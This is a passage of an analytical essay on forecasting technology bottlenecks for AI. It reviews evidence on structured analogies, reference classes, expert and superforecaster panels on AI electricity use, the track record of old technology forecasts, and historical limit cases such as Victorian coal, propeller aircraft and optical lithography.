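- Will innovation speed up, stay steady or slow down?

Their main example is a long dispute between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis. Both accept that a single technology follows an S-curve. Kurzweil thinks new technologies take over as old ones level off, so that progress as a whole grows exponentially. Modis thinks progress as a whole follows an S-curve too. Kurzweil has said they disagree only about how long the curves will take to level off.

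Forecasters have gone wrong with both kinds of curve. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, who had started from the growth of coal output, predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72% of the population. US internet use has since passed 90%.

Fisher and Severini describe the third question as a race between innovations and bottlenecks (obstacles to further innovation). Technology stagnates if bottlenecks multiply faster, but if innovations do, each one makes the next easier and progress speeds up. They conclude that the burden of proof is heavy for transformationalists, who have to show that machine intelligence is possible, that history follows stable long-run patterns and that exponential growth will continue.

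This describes Kurzweil well, but many forecasters need to assume much less. Binder's model of an economy run by robots, for example, assumes no law of history. Someone who gives AI a 30% chance of transforming the economy doesn't have to prove that exponential growth will continue, and a skeptic who is sure that growth won't continue also has to justify that claim.

The third question is also partly a matter of measurement. Fisher and Severini cite a 2020 study which found that research productivity halves about every 13 years, and they treat this as evidence against accelerating progress. But progress also depends on how much research people do:

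rate of progress = research effort × research productivity

If research productivity halves every 13 years, it falls by about 5% a year, so increasing research effort by 5.5% a year is enough to keep progress steady. If AI doubled the total effort every year, progress could speed up even as each researcher achieved less. Faster research would probably use up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain would be smaller than this simple calculation implies. Estimating how much smaller would take experiments and data.

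Their account is more convincing about why the two sides talk past each other. Narayanan and Kapoor report something similar from their discussions with the AI 2027 team, which keeps asking them for a detailed scenario of 2035 or 2045. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such scenarios make sense only to people who already share that team's assumptions. The two camps even disagree about how quickly people are adopting AI now, a question that better data could settle.

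Views about the course of history probably explain much of the disagreement about the 2040s, but they explain less of the disagreement about chip production in 2030. ASML and TSMC, for example, differ over whether there will be enough EUV machines, and they can find out who is right without a theory of history. Fisher and Severini accept that debates about the resources AI needs are technical.

### Testing an analogy

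Someone might argue that spending on AI will collapse because spending on telecoms did in 2001. A reader can test this claim, or a more hopeful one, with three questions.

People who expect a crash think of telecoms first, and people who don't may think of electricity, so a forecaster's choice of case can reflect the outcome they already expect. A fairer method is to write down a rule for choosing cases before looking at their outcomes. The rule could include every technology on which investors in one country spent more than 1% of national income in a single year. The forecaster then has to count every case that fits, including those that weaken their argument.

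Telecom companies believed a false figure for traffic and laid cable that nobody used. If the same thing were happening with AI, many chips would be sitting idle even though they had power. The current memory shortage suggests that the industry hasn't reached that point, but a glut could still follow, because customers who fear a shortage may order more than they need.

To estimate from history how likely an outcome is, a forecaster also needs cases that turned out the other way. For someone who predicts success, these are failed programs such as the nuclear-powered bomber. For someone who predicts a crash, they are expansions that paid for themselves, such as the factories TSMC built for smartphone chips in the 2010s, which historians write fewer books about. A forecaster who hasn't found any such expansions can still use the telecom bust to work out how an AI crash might happen, but has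 no basis for saying how likely it is.

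## Experiments and tournaments on human forecasting

Collecting several past cases before making a forecast might not make the forecast more accurate. Researchers have tested this and other methods by giving people questions with checkable answers and comparing how well each method did.

### Listing analogies before forecasting

People often stop looking once they find one analogy that supports their view. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine, its officials treated the Welsh port of Milford Haven as the most comparable site and looked no further. Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground near the port and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

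Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested a procedure meant to prevent this. An earlier working paper, Green and Armstrong's *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2004), describes five steps:

1. An administrator writes a short, neutral description of the situation and lists its possible outcomes.
2. The administrator recruits people who probably know of similar situations, ideally at least five.
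3. Each expert describes as many analogies as possible, without yet considering how similar they are.
4. The expert lists similarities and differences, rates each analogy from 0 to 10, and matches its outcome to one on the list.
5. The administrator turns the answers into a forecast by a fixed rule. In the experiment, the forecast was the outcome of the analogy that the expert rated most similar.

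Green and Armstrong asked experts to forecast the outcomes of eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover bid for a phone company and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. They disguised the conflicts where necessary so that the experts would not recognize them. Each conflict had three to six possible outcomes, and random guesses would have been right 28% of the time. Forecasts based on the experts' own judgment were right 32% of the time, and forecasts based on structured analogies were right 46% of the time. Much of the gain came from the dam dispute, where accuracy was 50% with the experts' own judgment and 92% with structured analogies. Without that dispute, the averages are 29% and 39%.

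Experts who could think of several analogies did much better than those who thought of one.

| Analogies the expert recalled | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 34% |
| One | 53 | 38% |
| Two or more | 44 | 56% |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 23 | 60% |

This doesn't prove that listing more analogies improves a forecast, because experts who recalled several may have understood the conflict better, and Green and Armstrong did not assign people to methods at random. General experience is an unlikely explanation, though, because experts with five or more years in conflict management did slightly worse than the others.

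Green and Armstrong tried four rules that combined all 210 analogies, and these were right only 39–40% of the time, so the advantage did not come from averaging either. A longer list may help mainly because it is more likely to include one close match.

In 22 cases, experts made a forecast that contradicted their own analogies. Only 25% of those forecasts were correct, whereas applying the fixed rule to the same analogies would have been right 45% of the time. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. In a related study of conflict forecasts, described in INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, high-confidence forecasts were right 28% of the time and low-confidence ones 41%.

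These results are a reason for caution about how some AI scenarios use history. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues pairs each of its four scenarios for 2030 with a single precedent. Passenger aircraft, which stopped getting faster around 1960, illustrate stalled progress, and DNA sequencing illustrates accelerating progress. The precedents help readers picture the scenarios, but one case for each is almost no evidence about which scenario is most likely.

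### Replacing one case with a weighted set

In *Robust analogizing and the outside view* (2012), Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer tested the use of larger sets of cases in business decisions. For private-equity investments, a reference class worked better than a few analogies the decision maker already knew. They also forecast film revenues with a method they called similarity-based forecasting. Lovallo explains in McKinsey's *How to take the ‘outside view’* that the method used ratings of how similar a new film was to 40 others, and the raters needed only a poster and a line or two of description.

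A simple way to use such ratings is a weighted average:

forecast = sum of (similarity × outcome) ÷ sum of similarities

Suppose a forecaster wants to know how long a new memory factory will take. Three earlier ones took 18, 24 and 36 months, and experts rate their similarity to the new one at 8, 6 and 4. These numbers are invented:

(8 × 18 + 6 × 24 + 4 × 36) ÷ (8 + 6 + 4) = 24 months

Using only the most similar factory would give 18 months. The weighted forecast is less sensitive to one lucky or unlucky project.

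This seems to conflict with Green and Armstrong's finding that combining analogies did worse than choosing the closest one. A possible explanation is that they asked for one outcome from a list, such as a strike or a settlement, and such outcomes can't be averaged. Revenues and construction times are quantities, so averaging lets errors from different cases partly cancel. Most bottleneck forecasts are also about quantities or dates, which favors using a weighted set of analogies.

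Forecasting sales from similar products has been less useful. A 1993 study of sales promotions, which Green and Armstrong cite, found that a method based on past cases was no more accurate than an expert buyer, although the study tested only two products. Goodwin and colleagues (2014) also reported weak results from using similar earlier products to forecast sales of new ones.

Analogies have worked better for predicting schedules. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was once part of a team designing a school curriculum, whose members expected to finish a proposal in 18 to 30 months. When Kahneman asked one of them about similar teams, the man recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team ended up taking eight years.

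An experiment by Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) supports the same conclusion. They asked 123 people how long a computer assignment would take them. Those who first thought of similar tasks were about twice as likely to finish within their estimate. This shows that their estimates were less optimistic, but not necessarily more accurate, since anyone can finish on time more often by doubling every estimate. Still, planners who underestimate lead times need to be less optimistic.

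### Training people to use comparison classes

The largest experiments on forecasting took place in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers estimated the probability of events such as elections, wars and treaties. Researchers call the top 2% of forecasters in a given year superforecasters. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) note in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that superforecasters stayed accurate over several years.

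The organizers measured accuracy by the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

The organizers randomly assigned some participants to take a training course that lasted less than an hour. It taught them to start from a comparison class (also called a reference class) and then adjust for the details of the case. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that the course improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%.

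This is better evidence than the structured-analogy experiment because participants were randomly assigned and made many more forecasts. But the effect was modest. A 10% improvement could lower a score of 0.20 to 0.18, which is the difference between forecasting 55% and 58% for an event that happens. The course also taught other skills, such as averaging several estimates, and Chang and colleagues did not measure the effect of each skill separately. So the improvement from comparison classes alone could be smaller than 6%.

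### How energy experts did

Forecasters of new technologies often ask specialists, who know about designs and plans that haven't yet affected the data. In 2015 researchers surveyed 163 wind power experts about future costs. Over the next five years, costs fell much faster than the experts had predicted. Wiser, Rand and colleagues (2021) then surveyed 140 experts, who expected costs to fall another 37–49% by 2050, to about half the level the 2015 group had predicted for that year.

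Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared experts' past cost forecasts for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. They did the same with forecasts from two simple models, Wright's law and Moore's law, using the data available at the time. The models did better overall. Their ranges were also more likely to include the actual cost, partly because the experts' ranges were too narrow. Both methods underestimated progress in almost every technology.

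For a technology with a long cost history, it therefore makes sense to start from the trend and ask experts what might change it. But experts' errors in forecasting costs are only weak evidence about how well they forecast production. An expert who underestimates how fast wind turbines will get cheaper could still be right about how long a factory takes to build.

### The 2022 tournament on AI and other risks

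In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They forecast AI progress as well as long-term dangers, and tried to change each other's minds.

The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that by 2025 an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. The experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. One surprise doesn't prove that a probability was wrong, but both groups also underestimated progress on several other AI tests. The superforecasters made this mistake despite their record on politics, possibly because AI was changing faster than the events they had practiced on.

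### An expert panel on electricity

FRI now runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, with 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organizations. Murphy and colleagues say they chose people policymakers would be likely to consult. They pay each expert up to $2,000 a year and weight the answers so that computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers count equally.

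The panel's second survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), asked what share of the country's electricity would go to training and running AI systems in 2027, 2030 and 2040. The survey had 277 experts and 58 superforecasters and ran from August 18 to September 15, 2025, when the estimated share was about 1%.

| | 2027 | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' median forecast | 4% | 7% | 12% |
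| Middle half of the experts' forecasts | 3–6.4% | 5–10% | 8–19.7% |
| Typical expert's own 50% range | 2–7% | 4.5–12% | 6–20% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 3% | 6% | 10% |

The second row shows how much the experts disagreed with one another, and the third shows how unsure a typical expert was. The typical expert saw a one-in-four chance that the share would end up below the range in the third row, and the same chance that it would end up above. For 2030, that range was wider than the disagreement among experts, so the 7% should not be read as a confident prediction.

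The forecasts also combine opinions about supply and demand. Some experts with low forecasts expected shortages of chips, permits or transmission lines. Others thought AI companies would run out of money or chips would become more efficient. Experts with high forecasts replied that companies would respond to more efficient chips by doing more computing. A few experts pointed out that electric cars could raise total electricity consumption, which would lower AI's share even if AI used the same amount. An expert with a low forecast was therefore not necessarily predicting a bottleneck.

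### Comparing the panel with trends and models

A rough calculation shows how much of a slowdown the median expert expected. Suppose that for five years sales of AI computing keep growing 2.5-fold a year and chips keep becoming 40% more energy-efficient, while total US consumption rises by 15% in all. AI's share would then be:

1% × (2.5 ÷ 1.4)⁵ ÷ 1.15 ≈ 16%

This assumes that the United States keeps its share of the world's chips and that the number in use grows as fast as sales. The result is more than twice the experts' median and above the typical expert's 50% range. So most of the panel expected something to slow the growth, whether scarce power, scarce chips or weaker demand.

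Model estimates from the same period were closer to the panel's forecast. In August 2025, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI estimated that US demand for AI power could rise from 5 GW to more than 50 GW by 2030, according to S&P Global. With the same 15% growth in total consumption, a tenfold rise would bring AI's share to about 9%.

EPRI published a new estimate in February 2026. Marshall (2026), in *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*, reports that it expected all data centers to use 9–17% of US electricity by 2030. ENGIE Resources' *Data Center Forecasts Continue to Rise* (2026) gives EPRI's figures for the present: data centers use 4–5%, and AI accounts for 15–25% of that. Other computing therefore uses about 3.6% of US electricity. If that share stayed the same, AI would use:

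9% − 3.6% ≈ 5%, up to 17% − 3.6% ≈ 13%

The panel's 7% is in the lower half of this range. The models' estimates are uncertain too. Berkeley Lab's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) estimates that all US data centers will use between 521 and 843 terawatt-hours in 2030.

Many panelists based their answers on forecasts that banks, consultants and research firms have since changed. One quoted a Bloomberg estimate that data centers would use 8.6% of US electricity by 2035. By July 2026, BloombergNEF expected 20% (James 2026, *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*). Panelists who relied on the older figure would presumably give a higher answer now. The panel's forecasts were also less independent than one would expect from 277 people, because many of them had read the same few reports.

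### What the newer surveys add

The Forecasting Research Institute plans to ask its recurring questions every year, which will show whether the experts have changed their minds about electricity. Its more recent surveys have covered other subjects. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the ninth survey, on dangers such as cybercrime and catastrophes caused by AI.

The eighth survey, from April and May 2026, provides an early check on the panel's forecasts. It asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a new model reached 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey closed. That gain took less than three weeks and was more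 than four-fifths of the median forecast improvement for the rest of the year.

Progress in mathematics also surprised the panel. In 2025 the experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027. These are seven famous problems, each with a $1 million prize, and mathematicians had solved only one. OpenAI published a solution to another, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, as Live Science reported that month. But the experts' low figure partly reflected the prize rules, which require a wait of at least two years after publication. Some experts thought this ruled out 2027 whatever AI achieved.

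These surprises suggest raising the panel's forecasts of AI capabilities, but they are a weaker reason to raise its forecast of electricity use. A new model can break a record on the day it is tested, while a data center needs buildings, chips and a power supply before it can run. More capable AI could increase electricity use by attracting customers and investment, but data centers would still take time to build.

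### Using these results for bottleneck forecasts

Most questions in the intelligence tournament had answers within about a year, so the results apply most directly to questions such as how much high-bandwidth memory SK Hynix will ship next year. Rapid growth makes the effect of timing errors larger, even over such short periods. A forecast that is one year late is wrong by about 4% if it concerns the cost of wind power and that cost falls by 4% a year, but by a factor of 2.5 if it concerns sales of AI computing and those sales grow 2.5-fold a year. Few of the tested questions were about an industry growing that fast, so forecast ranges that worked well in earlier tournaments may be too narrow for AI.

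The conflict experiments are relevant here because some bottlenecks depend on a few people's decisions. In one of the eight cases, experts predicted how many new plants a manufacturer considering an expensive new technology would commission. TSMC and the memory makers face much the same choice. Forecasts using structured analogies were right 38% of the time in that case, against 36% for unaided judgment and 33% for chance. There were only 22 forecasts in all, too few to show that the method fails for factory investments, but the results give no sign that its average gain across the eight conflicts would carry over to them.

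## How earlier predictions of technical limits turned out

Most tournament questions are resolved within a year or so, but many forecasts about AI extend to 2030 and beyond. To learn how forecasts over 10 to 30 years have done, researchers have checked old lists of predictions. These lists mostly name technologies that people expected, and contain few predictions of limits, such as a shortage of coal, so researchers have to examine predictions of limits case by case.

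### Scoring old forecasts

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute think tank listed 100 innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel of experts check them. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, eight judges rated each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that came true) to 5 (absurd), and a forecast passed if its average rating was 2 or lower. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the use of computers throughout business. Human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst-rated.

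About 45% of the forecasts passed, far fewer than Kahn and Wiener expected when they wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. They called a second list of less likely innovations even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Five-to-one odds mean a probability of 83%, so Muehlhauser infers that they gave everything on the main list a higher chance than that.

Other researchers have built larger databases. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested which features of a forecast affect its accuracy. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) used the same method on forecasts at least ten years ahead. She took 761 usable forecasts from 16 documents and found enough evidence to check 435 of them. For *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*,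 Kott and Perconti (2018) asked ten senior US Army scientists to grade predictions from the 1990s about weapons and equipment in 2020.

| Forecasts checked | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations | Average rating of 2 or better | About 45% |
| Technology forecasts 11 or more years ahead, in the 2013 database | Event happened close to the predicted date | 14% |
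| 435 forecasts on technology, population, the economy and other subjects | Event happened close to the predicted date | 35% |
| 81 military forecasts | Average score, with partial credit | 76% |
| The same 81 | At least half right | 81% |
| The same 81 | A promising direction for research | 89% |

In the two databases, "close" meant within 30% of the forecast period, so a ten-year forecast could be off by three years either way and a 30-year forecast by nine. The wider margin for longer forecasts may explain why Mullins found that forecasts of more than 20 years succeeded about as often (36%) as ten-year forecasts (34%).

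The results also depend on which documents are included. NASA's *Outlook for Space* was right in 19 of 28 cases, while a 1964 study by the research organization RAND was right in only 11 of 61. Forecasts based on quantitative trends succeeded 48% of the time and those based on expert judgment only 16%, but nearly all the expert forecasts came from the RAND study, which makes it hard to compare the methods.

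Two of Mullins's other conclusions are weaker than they sound. She reports that every method beat a random guess, which she estimated would succeed 21% of the time. But her test could only show that a method was worse than guessing. Expert judgment scored below 21%, but the sample was too small to rule out bad luck. She also found that events were as likely to come early as late, but that comparison leaves out about 190 of the 423 forecasts she analyzed, because their events had not happened. If many of those events are just late, the forecasts were too optimistic on the whole. *Futurism's Track Record*, a set of impressions from reading old predictions, also suggests that futurists have judged fairly well what would become feasible but have often expected it too soon.

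The military forecasts scored much higher partly because the test was easier. A technology counted if any country had a tested prototype, a product for sale or even an experimental unit in use. Kott and Perconti also removed vague statements before grading. The choice of forecasts can also affect a score. The nine forecasts about direct-fire weapons included one that laser weapons would be available and one that they would not, and a similar pair about electromagnetic guns. In each pair, one forecast was almost bound to be right. The category's average score was 0.50.

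Despite these differences, the studies agree that forecasts about computing were more accurate than most others. On Kahn and Wiener's list, about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication came true, against less than half in every other field. Albright credits the long, steady fall in the cost of computing, which was already visible in 1967. Military forecasts about sensing, communication and computing scored 0.87 on average, and those about vehicles, weapons and armor 0.65. Fye and colleagues also found forecasts about computers and robots more accurate than others. *The future is not what it used to be* (1998) observes that someone extending the trends of 1966 would have expected too much change almost everywhere except in electronics. Most AI bottlenecks are in factories and power supplies, so the success rate of forecasts about physical technologies is probably the better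 guide to them.

### Why the records are hard to learn from

Luke Muehlhauser commissioned Mullins's study for the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and was disappointed by how little he could learn from it. He explains why in *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*.

Many old forecasts are too vague to check. For example, a 1964 forecast predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but nobody said how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. A precise forecast, such as one from 1980 that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000, is easy to compare with the census figures. Even a precise forecast can be uncheckable, though, if no agency kept the right statistics.

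Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so a reader can't tell whether someone who was right half the time had claimed 50% confidence, which would be a good result, or 90%, which would be a poor one. The records don't show how hard the questions were either. A person can score well by predicting only what everybody already expects, and a reader can't detect this without a comparison, such as a simple trend or a survey from the same year. Muehlhauser did not find Mullins's random-guess estimate a convincing substitute for such a comparison.

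Few of the forecasters expected anyone to check their work, so they had little reason to be careful. A modern forecast with a precise question and stated probabilities would avoid some of these problems, so the old success rates don't transfer directly to forecasts about AI. It isn't clear whether those rates are too low or too high.

### How graders reach different verdicts

Karnofsky takes a more favorable view in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He wanted people who had thought about future technology but were not famous for being right, so he chose the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The firm Arb Research searched about a third of their nonfiction for predictions and graded each one right, wrong or ambiguous, counting near misses as ambiguous.

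Karnofsky excludes the ambiguous group from his success rates. A stricter grader would count these near misses as failures. The table shows both calculations for predictions at least 30 years ahead.

| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Success rate without the ambiguous group | Success rate if it counts as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
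| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

The choice of scoring rule matters more for some subsets of predictions. Asimov's success rate on purely technological predictions is 73% by the lenient rule and 48% by the strict one. The strict rule is somewhat unfair because some of these predictions were unclear rather than wrong, so a fair figure lies between the two.

The choice of which forecasters to grade can matter even more. Ray Kurzweil has counted 86% of his own predictions as correct or essentially correct. But Karnofsky reports that outside graders rated about as many of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 false as true, and rated 52% of his predictions for 2019 flatly false. A critic who samples futurists known for bold claims will therefore reach a worse verdict than one who samples Asimov.

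Graders have to decide how much credit to give easy predictions. Heinlein, for example, correctly predicted that nobody would invent time travel, but of his predictions that Arb Research rated difficult, one was right and 16 were wrong.

Karnofsky's conclusion is modest enough to hold under the stricter scoring. He argues that if forecasts of transformative AI are about as reliable as Asimov's, people should take them seriously. A one-in-three chance of an enormous change justifies preparation, but not a plan that works only if the forecast comes true. Epoch AI also cites the futurists' record to defend exploratory engineering, but most of these predictions were casual remarks, so they are little evidence of how often detailed designs work.

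### Coal in Victorian Britain

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons asked how long coal could support Britain's growth. The country had mined 83.6 million tons in 1861, and output was rising by about 3.5% a year. The geologist Edward Hull had estimated that about 83 billion tons lay within 4,000 feet of the surface. At the 1861 rate of mining, this would last about 1,000 years. With 3.5% growth it would last only 104:

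83.6 million × (1.035¹⁰⁴ − 1) ÷ 0.035 ≈ 83 billion tons

Jevons thought that Britain's mines would get deeper and its coal more expensive until growth slowed, though he didn't expect the coal to run out. He thought industry would move to countries with larger coalfields, above all the United States. He also argued that more efficient engines would not reduce coal use, because people would use more power as it got cheaper.

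Much of William Stanley Jevons's forecast in *The Coal Question* (1865) was right. He argued that British coal output could not keep growing at its existing rate. At that rate it would have reached 467 million tons in 1911, but it peaked at 287 million in 1913. The United States had overtaken Britain as a coal producer by 1900. Jevons was wrong about substitutes, because he thought the supply of petroleum was too limited to replace coal. Oil, gas and nuclear power later replaced much of the coal Britain used, and the country closed its last deep mine in 2015 with billions of tons still in the ground.

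The limit on British coal was real, but it did not permanently limit British energy. A correct forecast about one input can still mislead people about total output, because the minimum rule assumes that nobody finds a replacement for that input.

### The limit on propeller aircraft

Early airliners could not fly far enough to compete well with trains and ships. American designs of the 1930s, especially the Douglas DC3, solved that problem, and manufacturers then spent two decades enlarging them. Between 1936 and 1956, Douglas doubled the speed of its piston-engine airliners and increased their range and maximum weight fivefold, according to *Scaling Trajectories in Civil Aircraft (1913-1997)* (Frenken and Leydesdorff, 2000).

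Engineers could see that this would end, because propellers work badly near the speed of sound. The tips of the blades get there first, since they move forward with the plane while they also turn:

tip speed = √(forward speed² + turning speed²)

At the height where airliners cruise, sound travels at about 300 meters per second. If the tips turn at 240 meters per second, they reach the speed of sound when the plane is flying at only 180, or about 650 km/h:

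√(180² + 240²) = 300

The historian Edward Constant used the term "presumptive anomaly" for this kind of warning, in which theory shows that a technology will fail under future conditions although it still works well today. The warning gave engineers a reason to start on a replacement early. Frank Whittle applied for a patent on a jet engine in 1930, and by 1958 the Boeing 707 was carrying passengers across the Atlantic at more than 900 km/h.

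The prediction about propellers was correct and still holds. Propeller planes are still used on short routes, where speed matters less. Jets avoided the limit, but even though a world war sped up the work, 22 years passed between Whittle's application and the first jet airline service in 1952. Wide adoption of a good design took longer. Frenken and Leydesdorff compared the proportions of 143 aircraft and found that Boeing soon scaled the 707 into other models, but the industry as a whole converged on a common turbofan design only after the Boeing 767, which entered service in 1982.

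### The end of optical lithography

Chipmakers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask. From the late 1970s on, engineers repeatedly predicted that light would soon be too coarse for this, first for lines about one micrometer (1,000 nanometers) wide and then for lines half that width. The economist Rebecca Henderson described these mistaken forecasts in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (1995). The usual formula for the narrowest line shows where the predictions went wrong:

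line width = k × wavelength ÷ NA

NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor k depends on the rest of the process, such as the mask and the light-sensitive coating on the wafer. The values below are typical of each period.

| | k | Wavelength (nanometers) | NA | Line width (nanometers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1970s | 0.8 | 436 | 0.28 | 1,250 |
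| Around 2010 | 0.28 | 193 | 1.35 | 40 |
| First EUV production, 2019 | 0.32 | 13.5 | 0.33 | 13 |

Between the first two rows, lines became about 31 times narrower. Shorter wavelengths contributed only a factor of 2.3. Better lenses contributed a factor of 4.8, partly because engineers put water between the lens and the wafer, and better masks and coatings contributed 2.9. A forecaster who assumed that lenses, masks and coatings would not improve would have predicted a minimum line width that was far too wide. Chipmakers later went below 40 nanometers by printing a single layer in several exposures.

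The skeptics of optical lithography were wrong, but so were the people promoting its replacements. IBM and others spent years developing X-ray lithography, which never reached mass production. Researchers in Japan produced the first extreme ultraviolet (EUV) images in the mid-1980s. In the early 2000s Intel planned to use EUV in production before 2010, but the light sources were still much too weak, and chipmakers did not use it in volume until about 2019.

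Putting water under the lens took about five years from serious proposal to production, because it modified a machine that chipmakers already used. EUV took more than 30 years, because it needed new light sources, mirrors, masks and coatings. Similarly, improvements to existing machines could arrive in time to raise the EUV ceiling that Patel calculated for 2030, but a new kind of lithography that is still in the laboratory almost certainly could not.

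### Computers and the electricity supply

In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills argued in *Forbes* that the United States would have to burn more coal to run its computers. They wrote that the internet already used 8% of the country's electricity and that computers as a whole used 13%. They thought the digital economy could use half within a decade.

Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher at Berkeley Lab, and colleagues checked the estimate and found that it overstated the internet's share about eightfold. Huber and Mills had assumed that a personal computer and its accessories drew about 1,000 watts, but a typical computer and monitor drew less than 200. The Berkeley group later estimated that office computers and network equipment used about 2% of US electricity, or 3% including telephone equipment and electronics manufacturing.

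Official forecasters later overestimated too, though by less. In 2007 the Environmental Protection Agency calculated that US data centers had used about 61 terawatt-hours the year before and would need more than 100 by 2011 if trends continued. Berkeley Lab later estimated that they used only about 70 in 2014. The agency had said that efficiency measures could prevent the increase, and companies adopted many of them. Eric Masanet, Koomey and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the world's data centers did more than six times as much computing in 2018 as in 2010, with only 6% more electricity.

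Companies cannot repeat some of these savings. An older data center might use a watt for cooling and other overhead for every watt that reached the computers, while the best ones now use about a tenth of a watt. This change cut total power from 2.0 to 1.1 watts per watt of computing, a saving of 45%. Removing the remaining overhead would save only another 9%.

By 2023 data centers were using more than 4% of US electricity. Huber and Mills were right that computing could become a major user of power, but badly wrong about how much it used in 1999 and how fast that would grow. They predicted a strain on the grid without measuring how much power the machines used. Koomey's correction was right for its time, but anyone who took it to mean that computing would never need much power would have been wrong about the 2020s.

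### The problem with famous mistakes

In 1896 the physicist Lord Kelvin wrote that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith" in any form of flight except ballooning. The Wright brothers flew seven years later. Popular collections of bad predictions often quote him, and readers may conclude that experts who call something impossible are usually wrong.

People remember Kelvin's remark because it was wrong, but they rarely quote doubts that proved correct. Kahn and Wiener's list shows that serious people once expected mines dug with nuclear explosives, but few readers could name anyone who doubted it. People also forget failed promises. IBM worked for years on superconducting computers before canceling the project in 1983, and hardly anyone outside the field mentions it now.

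A small example shows how much this can distort a base rate. Suppose experts made 100 predictions that some technology would hit a limit, and 70 were right and 30 wrong. Writers repeat half of the wrong ones, because they are funny, and only two of the right ones. A reader then finds 15 wrong predictions and two right ones:

share that seem wrong = 15 ÷ (15 + 2) ≈ 88%

share that were wrong = 30 ÷ 100 = 30%

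More generally, the odds in the collection equal the true odds multiplied by how much more often a wrong prediction survives than a right one. In the example, the true odds of being wrong are 30 to 70, and a wrong prediction is 17.5 times as likely to survive:

(30 ÷ 70) × 17.5 = 7.5, or 15 to 2

Nobody knows what shares of the right and wrong predictions people still remember, so a reader can't use a list of famous mistakes to estimate how often predictions were wrong. A longer list doesn't help if people chose its entries the same way.

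The coal, aircraft, lithography and electricity cases are also well known, and they have the same weakness. They can show how engineers get around a limit and how long that takes, but not how often it happens. Estimating that requires a list of predicted limits written before the outcomes were known. The semiconductor industry's official roadmaps contain such a list, because for years they marked in red the future requirements for which engineers knew of no workable manufacturing solution. Counting how many of those requirements the industry met on time, met late or abandoned would give a base rate for how predicted bottlenecks turn out in the industry that now supplies AI's chips.

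## The AI build-out since 2022 compared with its forecasts

Unlike many older predictions, most forecasts about the AI build-out since 2022 give a number and a date. Few of those dates have passed, but companies have built enough to show which forecasts are on course.

### What companies have built

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has disclosed its capacity year by year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts the power of the data centers OpenAI rents into H100-equivalents.

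| End of year | Power (GW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 103,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 386,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,743,000 |

Power roughly tripled each year. Computing capacity grew faster, about 17-fold in two years, because newer chips perform more computation per watt. The last conversion is uncertain, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

Epoch AI's middle estimates for the other leading labs at the end of 2025 are 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Including OpenAI, the total is about 6.1 million.

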